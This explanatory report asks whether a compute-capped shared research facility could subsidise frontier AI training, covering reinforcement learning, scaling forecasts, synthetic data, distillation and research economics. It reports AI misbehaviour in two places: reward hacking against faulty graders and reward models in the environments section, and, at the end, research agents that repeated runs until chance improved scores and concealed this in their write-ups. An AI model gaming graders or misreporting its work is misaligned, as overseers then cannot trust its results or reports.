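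DeepSeek developed GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions and generating 64 answers to each, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token (2 to generate the token and 6 to train on it), one pass through all the questions needs at most about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of the facility's limit, plus some compute for the model that scored the answers. Barnett's survey doesn't cover GRPO, but GRPO fits his pattern of important ideas coming from small experiments.

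DeepSeek later applied GRPO to a model nearly a hundred times larger. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), promising experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters gave the company the confidence to train one with 660 billion. Training the first version, R1-Zero, took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips.

### How large is a reinforcement-learning experiment?

Some useful experiments are very small. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) tested training choices on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using four older chips for at most a day. Other experiments improve how a model's output is graded. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a model to write research reports and graded them with more detailed checklists. The model needed 140 training steps to become competitive with an earlier system that had taken 1,900. The whole project cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for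 the earlier system, though other differences between the two may explain part of the saving. *Glasseek* (2026) describes similar training for a 9-billion-parameter model, which took about 1,536 chip-hours.

The table multiplies each run's chip-hours by the chip's top speed, which gives an upper limit on its FLOP.

| Run | Chip-hours | Upper limit on FLOP | Compared with a limit of 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
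| *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* | 96 (A40) | 5 × 10^19 | 1/200 |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | 750 (A100) | 8 × 10^20 | 1/12 |
| *Glasseek* | 1,536 (assuming H100) | 5.5 × 10^21 | 1/2 |
| Khatri and colleagues, test of one design choice | 3,500–4,000 (GB200) | 3 × 10^22 | 3 times |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 101,000 (H800) | 3.6 × 10^23 | 36 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 100,000 (GB200) | 9 × 10^23 | 90 times |

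These upper limits can be far too high for reinforcement learning. In a typical run, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips just to write answers, a job in which chips spend much of their time moving data. Their runs of 16,000 chip-hours had roughly 10,700 steps, with 768 answers per step and at most 16,384 tokens for each question and answer. Counting 8 FLOP per parameter per token, such a run takes at most

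10,700 × 768 × 16,384 × 8 × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP

which is just below the facility's limit. The same run measured by chip time comes to 1.4 × 10^23, or 14 times the limit. An operator that goes by chip time would refuse much of the serious research on reinforcement-learning methods, and one that counts operations would admit nearly all of it. If the operator classed the writing of answers as running a finished model and left it out, the count would fall by another quarter.

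### Predicting the result of a longer run

Khatri and colleagues wanted to give reinforcement learning something like the scaling laws of pre-training. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. Most experiments trained the 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with answers that a program can check, and every 100 steps the team measured how often it solved 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the results with

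R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of problems solved after compute C, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours and combined the best into one recipe. They checked the recipe by reversing one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours, then trained with the full recipe for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run, excluding the noisy first 1,500 chip-hours, gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the model levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data. Three repeated runs of the recipe suggested a margin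 of error of about 0.02.

The formula also shows why a short comparison can favour the wrong method. Take two invented methods that start at 0.2 and have B = 1.7. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.65 and reaches half its gain after 4,000. After 2,000 hours, the models solve 43% and 31% of the problems, but after 50,000 hours they solve 50% and 64%. Khatri and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in practice when longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to better final results. A small technical correction, computing the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers, gave one of the largest improvements, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

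This is a much weaker forecast than Meta's for Llama 3. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from its first half, with the same model and problems. For Scout they extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000. They did not predict a large model's result from a small model's, and they leave laws that cover model size to future work. A user of the facility could therefore find out which of two methods has the higher ceiling for a small model, but a developer would have to trust that the order stays the same for a large one. R1 and Scout are encouraging examples, but companies have little reason to publish failures.

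The accounting rule also matters here. The first 1,500 hours, which the team left out of its fits, already come to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP when compute is measured by chip time. An operator using this measure would stop each run before its results became useful for a forecast.

### Do environments for weak models work for strong ones?

Tasks do become too easy as models improve. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will almost always produce a mix of right and wrong answers in 16 attempts. At 99%, all 16 are correct in 85% of cases, and those attempts give GRPO no training signal. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems once the model solved at least 90% of its attempts, which raised the model's performance ceiling. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task once the success rate reached around 70%. Most tasks in a collection that suits a small model may therefore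 be too easy for a frontier model before its developer starts training on them.

Builders can avoid much of this without a large training run, because they can find out how hard a task is by running a strong model on it. Interviewees typically wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Anyone at the facility could calibrate tasks this way against the best models available for download. Some developers also keep tasks that the current model always fails, since these can become useful after more training. A person has to solve such a task first to show that it is possible.

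Faulty graders are a harder problem. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing what the task's author intended. For example, a coding model might find the original fix in the repository's later history if the builder forgot to remove it. The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder described "many many iterations" of checking. Even if a weak model can't fool a grader, a stronger one may find a flaw in it.

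The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model (a trained model that scores answers) may no longer be good enough once the model in training has improved, and describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, training exploited flaws in a reward model for helpfulness, so scores rose while performance on complex reasoning fell. Both cases concern a model that changes during training, and neither compares small models with large ones. A program that checks the final answer to a maths problem has fewer weaknesses to exploit than the trained reward models in these cases, so environments with such programs are probably the safest to pass on to larger models.

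Tests can also reject correct work, which matters more as models get better at finding solutions the test writer didn't foresee. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, and an audit of 138 of the tasks found serious faults in 59.4%, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The same article describes Chinese developers that measure how much purchased data improves a model and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. A frontier developer would have to run similar checks on environments from the facility, which would offset part of the savings from not building them itself.

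Training on one kind of task may also improve performance on others. DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-parameter model only on English-style school and competition maths from two sources, yet its score on CMATH, a set of Chinese problems, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. That gain was still within maths, as was the improvement of Khatri and colleagues' model on AIME, a harder maths competition. With small batches, however, their model's scores on outside tests stopped rising while its score on problems like those in training continued to improve. In Barber and Denain's interviews, one founder said that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. This is one reason developers pay for tasks that closely resemble office work and software engineering.

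Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that better environments are unlikely to push AI progress above its existing trend. It responds to the argument that companies have so far trained on poor environments and will make a sudden leap once they get good ones. If Redwood Research is right, a large supply of good environments from the facility wouldn't cause a leap. Those environments could still help developers stay on the trend, and developers would probably depend on them more under a cap that stopped pre-training runs from growing.

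## How does synthetic data carry capability past a run-size limit?

A model can train on the text of another model's successful attempt at a task, and developers now produce large amounts of this text for that purpose. A small run may be enough to train a model on it, even if the model that wrote it came from a training run hundreds of times larger than the facility's limit. Developers can also take the text out of the facility and use it in a training run of any size elsewhere.

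### Four ways to make training data

In rewriting, a developer has a model rewrite real web pages and mixes the results with ordinary web text for pre-training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 7 billion parameters to turn some pages into clear English like that of Wikipedia and others into questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the model has to write well but doesn't need to know much.

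A model can also invent new material. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. In programming, a new problem is useful only with tests to check whether a solution is correct. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems whose original tests weren't public. It had an older model write programs that produce test cases, threw out the cases that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that exposed mistakes in solutions known to be wrong.

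Once such a check exists, a developer can keep only the answers that pass it:

1. A model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program runs the tests or compares the final answer with the known one. Where the wording can vary, a second model makes the comparison.
3. The developer discards wrong solutions, and also correct ones that are hard to read, for example because they switch between languages.
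4. A model trains on the rest.

If the model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, each correct solution takes four attempts on average, so filtering out the failures can multiply the compute needed to generate the data.

Distillation uses the output of one model, the teacher, to train another, the student, which is usually smaller. In the original method, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that developers now also use the word for training on the teacher's finished text. This is much easier, because anyone who can collect a model's answers can do it.

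All four methods consist mostly of running a finished model, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Some legal rules count this as training compute, but the facility's run-size limit doesn't. Applying the limit to generation jobs too would change little, because a model writes each answer independently. A user could split a million answers among a thousand jobs and get the same data.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

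DeepSeek's dataset for R1 had 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Roughly three quarters of the examples were filtered solutions to reasoning problems, written by an intermediate version of R1. The rest covered things like writing and translation, and some of them came from the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Both models use 37 billion parameters on each token, so writing the whole dataset once takes

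2 × 37 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^9 ≈ 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP

and training a student with 32 billion parameters on it once takes

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^9 ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

The real numbers were higher. DeepSeek's students went through the data two or three times, so training the 32-billion-parameter student took as much as 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the facility's limit. The company also generated many solutions that it then discarded. It reports that creating the data took 5,000 H800 chip-hours and cost $10,000, which is at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips ran at top speed. That upper bound is less than half a percent of the teacher's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A research group with 100 of the facility's H100s could generate such a dataset in about two days and train the student in less than one.

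*DeepSeek-R1* gives the students' scores on AIME, an easier maths test (MATH-500), difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). For comparison, it includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

| Model | FLOP for one pass | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 4 × 10^19 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
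| Student, 7 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 3.6 × 10^20 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 8.3 × 10^20 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 70 billion | 1.8 × 10^21 | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 (teacher) | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Every student in the table would fit within the limit, even with three passes through the data, but these totals leave out the students' earlier training. DeepSeek started from models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and Meta's Llama 3 series. One student, which scored 50.4% on AIME, started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Meta had probably used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train that model, some 3,500 times as much as one pass through DeepSeek's data. So the small training step depends on two large runs that someone else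 has already done, one for the teacher and one for the student, and downloadable models provide the results of both.

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model could have learned as much on its own. It trained the same base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers per step. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. If those answers averaged 5,000 tokens, this training took about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than twice as much as the distillation. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. A later attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths reached 22.3%, compared with 55.5% for the distilled model of that size. Small models can evidently learn from long chains of reasoning that they would rarely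 find by trial and error.

### Catching up with the frontier

None of the students in the table beat R1 on any of the four tests. Distillation mainly helps a developer approach an existing model, so Epoch AI separates it from inventing better methods, which can put a developer ahead.

How much compute distillation saves a developer in catching up depends heavily on the test. For models distilled from R1, Epoch AI finds that distillation replaced several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. The saving is smaller across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Users comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, though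 the smaller one does noticeably worse on some tests. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but not ten.

The quality of the teacher matters too. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert dates the success of synthetic data in that field to the arrival of models as good as GPT-4. Earlier models such as Llama 2 weren't reliable enough to write or judge examples. Training the largest Llama 2 model took roughly 80 times the facility's compute limit. Better methods have since lowered the compute needed for a good teacher, but a model trained entirely below the limit is still likely to be a poor teacher. Users of the facility can avoid this problem as long as they can download models from larger runs.

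### Can a model improve on its own answers?

A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, and a model trained on everything it wrote would learn its own mistakes too. Filtering the output helps because the check adds information that the model didn't have. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but solved 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A program with the answer key can pick out the successful attempts, and a model trained on them can learn to succeed more often on the first try, although problems it never solves add no training data.

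DeepSeek used its filtered data in this way. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the intermediate version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on the full dataset. Three passes over the data take about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is also below the facility's limit even though the model has 671 billion parameters.

The new version scored higher on 14 of 21 measures than the version that had written the reasoning data. Its score rose from 74.0% to 78.1% on AIME and from 25.6% to 44.8% on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test. It did worse on some tests of knowledge and reading, and its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. A second stage of reinforcement learning then turned it into the released R1.

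This is fairly good evidence that text can preserve what a model learned in reinforcement learning, and that a large model can recover it through a small fine-tuning run. It is weaker evidence that training a model on its own answers improves the model. DeepSeek attributes the jump in code editing to the software engineering and other non-reasoning examples in the dataset, and didn't test the filtered reasoning solutions separately. R1 was close to the frontier when it came out, with an AIME score slightly above OpenAI o1's. There is no comparable record for the closed companies now at the frontier, though Lambert writes that leading models need synthetic data to reach it.

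### Rewritten text for pre-training

The most systematic evidence on pre-training comes from Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, who trained more than 1,000 models with between 100 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with rewritten pages, invented textbooks and mixtures of these. All the models had the same design and were tested on the same human-written text.

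A mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text worked best. With large amounts of data, models trained on this mixture reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web text. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks beat web text only after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

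The team also varied the rewriting model. Models trained on pages rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were better than those trained on pages from a 3-billion-parameter one. Using a 70-billion-parameter rewriter brought no further improvement, and in the Wikipedia-like style the results were consistently worse. If the benefit came from the rewriter's greater knowledge, the largest rewriter should have helped most. DatologyAI, a company that sells curated training data, also argues that synthetic data does more than pass on a stronger model's knowledge. It reports that 8-billion-parameter models train up to 7.7 times faster on its data than on open web data. A frontier developer could therefore benefit from rewritten text even though no better model exists to write it.

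It would also be cheap to produce. Suppose a developer wants a third of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Writing 5.2 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes

2 × 8 × 10^9 × 5.2 × 10^12 ≈ 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP

and reading the original pages roughly doubles this. The total is about 0.4% of the final run's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the data would pay for itself if it lowered the compute needed for that run by half a percent. The hypothetical facility could produce it in about half a day at the efficiency of training, or in several days at the lower efficiency of generating text. Its users would not need to start a single training run.

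It is uncertain whether the gain would persist in a run of that size. The largest runs by Kang and colleagues took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is an eighth of the facility's limit and roughly 1/30,000 of Meta's final run. Their fitted curves predicted the loss of their own largest models to within half a percent, but those models were only slightly bigger than the ones used for the fit. Extrapolated further, the curves give mixed evidence. With unlimited parameters and data, nearly every mixture with synthetic text has a lower estimated loss than web text. But larger models tolerate a high share of synthetic text less well, and the advantage of textbooks over web text shrinks as models grow. Kang and colleagues call for tests above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which the facility would refuse.

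### Where synthetic data falls short

A model writes common phrases and typical solutions more readily than unusual ones. A second model trained on its output sees fewer rare cases, and its own output is narrower still. After several rounds of this, quality can drop sharply, an effect known as model collapse. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which as little as 1% synthetic text harmed a small model trained on children's stories. In their own experiments, models trained on rewritten pages showed no such decline, but those trained on invented textbooks showed signs of it. Web pages used a slightly wider range of words than the synthetic text but didn't produce the best models. The study covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so it didn't test what happens when each generation of models writes the data for the next.

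Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data*, an older review of industry practice, describes two fairly simple defences. Developers filter heavily, and they add each new batch to the existing data instead of replacing it, so the best human-written examples can stay in the collection through every round.

Synthetic data can also improve test scores more than it improves the model. A developer finds a benchmark on which its model does badly, generates similar examples and trains on them. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* warns that the model may then adapt to the type and format of the test, which would explain why some models with excellent scores disappoint their users. The gains can be uneven. R1's smallest student, for example, outscores GPT-4o by 9 percentage points on MATH-500 but trails it by 16 points on science questions.

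Much is lost when the student is very small. The AIME score falls from 72.6% for the student with 32 billion parameters to 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion, although both trained on the same text. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. This makes it harder to get around a cap by distilling a frontier model into a tiny one, but the facility's limit doesn't require a tiny student. It allows three passes through DeepSeek's data even for a student with 100 billion active parameters. Epoch AI adds that a developer will probably still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in many different environments.

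### The dispute over American models

Demand for such data has become a diplomatic problem. Six Chinese developers have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of sharing premium subscriptions among teams and of using resellers to get around regional blocks and terms of use. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used answers from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

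China rejects the accusation. Its commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese examples (The Straits Times, 2026, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*).

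Some of the American claims are hard to assess from outside. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after R1, so that claim can only concern later versions. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company denies deliberately using OpenAI's output in pre-training V3, but the denial doesn't cover post-training. The company also acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

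People close to the matter also disagree on how much distillation explains. A Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), quotes a US official who says Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The practice isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. A former Alibaba engineer said its appeal was that the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. In one case, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

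Much larger collections exist. Anthropic has said that MiniMax obtained over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI uses, that would be about 130 billion tokens, 30 times as many as in DeepSeek's dataset. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the facility's limit would prevent the training run but not the generation of the data. The facility's users would have to rely on downloadable teachers, which are some months behind the best closed models. But no provider could block their accounts or, as NSA, CISA and FBI recommend to American companies, subtly alter the answers to make them less useful for training.

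## When does a shared facility's compute subsidise frontier training?

Scaling laws, training methods, environments and data can all leave the facility and end up in a much larger training run elsewhere. For this to amount to a subsidy, the result has to help large runs, someone has to be able to make such a run later, and the facility has to have made a difference, because a result that others would have reached just as soon adds nothing. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate:

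expected subsidy = S × p × a

Here S is the compute the result would save in later large runs, p is the probability that those runs take place, and a is the probability that nobody would have found the result in time without the facility.

In the earlier example, a group used 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP to find a method whose gain fell to 1.1 in a run of 10^26 FLOP. S is then about 9 × 10^24 FLOP for each such run. If p is 50% and a is 20%, the expected subsidy is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the group used, even though the method works at scale. If the run is certain and nobody else was looking for the method, the subsidy is ten times as large.

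### A cap that lasts, ends or leaks

If every state obeys a permanent ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, p is zero for those runs, whatever the facility's users discover. Their results still help legal runs, but a gain of 1.1 saves at most 9 × 10^22 FLOP in a supervised run at the limit, worth about $90,000 at MIRI's price. The bigger problem under a lasting cap is that better methods make legal runs more capable. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could recover from tampering with chip-monitoring hardware. He expects governments would need at least some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

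Under a temporary cap, p may be close to one, but developers have to wait until the cap ends to use everything that researchers found in the meantime. Suppose the cap lasts five years and methods improve 1.57-fold a year, the rate that Patel and Han measured in very small runs, for a total gain of 9.5-fold. If the facility contributed a tenth of this progress (measured in logarithms), its share is a factor of 1.25, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs a fifth less compute. That saves 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, while the facility used 6.3 × 10^26 over the five years, so it would take about thirty such runs to save as much compute as the facility used. The one-tenth share is invented, and developers would also rediscover some of the methods once they could run large experiments again, so the facility's work on those methods would save compute only in runs that took place before the rediscovery.

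If some states ignore the cap, large runs will continue. The facility can refuse users from those states, but it can't keep them from reading published papers. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s would need nine and a half months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a published method that made training 1.5 times as efficient would cut that to just over six. The states that obey the cap pay for the research but can't use it in a large run. The state outside the cap can also do the large tests that the facility refuses. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few such states. He also warns that governments may stockpile chips before a ban and that researchers may move to countries that are hard to monitor.

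### What developers spend outside the final run

Developers already spend most of their research money on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. The most direct evidence is Denain and Wu's comparison of three companies for Epoch AI.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
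| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated how many FLOP each released model had taken and converted this into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

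Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. The estimates assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million, roughly twice MIRI's round figure. Spending in each period is matched with models released about a quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release.

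The OpenAI row is an older Epoch AI estimate, based on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. The reports put 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024, or $5 billion including training. Most of the cost of the final training runs came from GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 3 to 5.5 months.

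All three shares are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs is a guess at the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. The figure for Z.ai's spending leaves out the hardware it owns.

These percentages are also shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Chips in a final run stay busy almost all the time, while in research they often sit idle between jobs or repeat a failed one. If final runs reach 35% utilisation and everything else reaches 15%, a company that spends a tenth of its compute budget on final runs uses about a fifth of its FLOP on them.

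The other nine tenths can't all be counted as research that would fit under the facility's limit either, because it includes models that a company trained and never released, large rehearsals for the final run, and synthetic data generation. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $22,000, so OpenAI's $4.5 billion would have paid for about 200,000 such runs, or 550 a day. Much of the money must have gone to bigger jobs, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

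The spending figures give a sense of the facility's size. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $175 million. That is close to what Z.ai spent on everything other than final runs, and 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Budgets have grown a lot since then.

### Are chips or people the bottleneck?

More compute speeds up research only if researchers are short of it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole project.

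A standard formula with a constant σ combines compute K and labour L into research effort:

effort = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where γ is the weight of compute. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, ten times the compute and the same staff give the following results.

| σ | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times, and never more than 2 with any amount of compute |
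| 0 | No change |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the wages, staff numbers, compute and chip prices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that compute and labour are close substitutes.

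The companies' models grew over the same period, however, and an experiment that is informative about a large model may have to be large too. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute:

number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute of frontier models

Here x depends on how far researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is good enough, x is 1,000. By this measure, research became more expensive, because the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still kept shifting their spending towards compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with people. The second estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of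 zero would make the two inputs perfect complements.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they say that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown casts further doubt on the assumption, since it implies that final runs cost about $0.5 billion of the $3 billion that OpenAI called training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill later argued that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that researchers should run experiments to settle it.

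The two versions also have different implications for the facility. If raw compute is what counts, all of its chips help. If near-frontier experiments are what counts, its contribution depends on how large those experiments must be. The facility's limit per experiment is 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a frontier run of 10^26. It can run 12,600 experiments of that size a year if they are informative, but it can't run any of the experiments researchers need if those take 10^24 FLOP.

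The facility's users also have more labour relative to compute than the companies in the data. A university group with good ideas and eight chips therefore gains a lot from extra chips, even if σ is low. A frontier company with hundreds of thousands of chips might gain more from hiring another good researcher than from extra chips.

Some models leave labour out altogether. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long people need for them. This length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model it depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and A improves only through experiments:

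yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ is the effect of adding more of it, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

In the model, if all compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast, and so the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. With OpenAI's own spending forecasts as input, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

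Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a reasonably good fit. That part describes how task length depends on training compute. The test doesn't show that experiments are the only source of better algorithms, which they assumed partly to keep the mathematics simple. An appendix adds human labour, and the result stays the same only if labour and compute slow down together. Under a global cap they might not, because thousands of skilled people would still be looking for ways to use the chips they had.

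### AI agents as researchers

Labour may also stop being scarce, because AI agents already do part of the work. But two tests from 2026 suggest that agents still can't run a research project alone.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. The benchmark was a recent method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the benchmark method's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for its much slower training, and most of the idea seemed to come from older work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups.

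GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently learned about the human method in training, got the best score by rebuilding part of it, but still fell short. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used broader questions. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credit for experiments. Those researchers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

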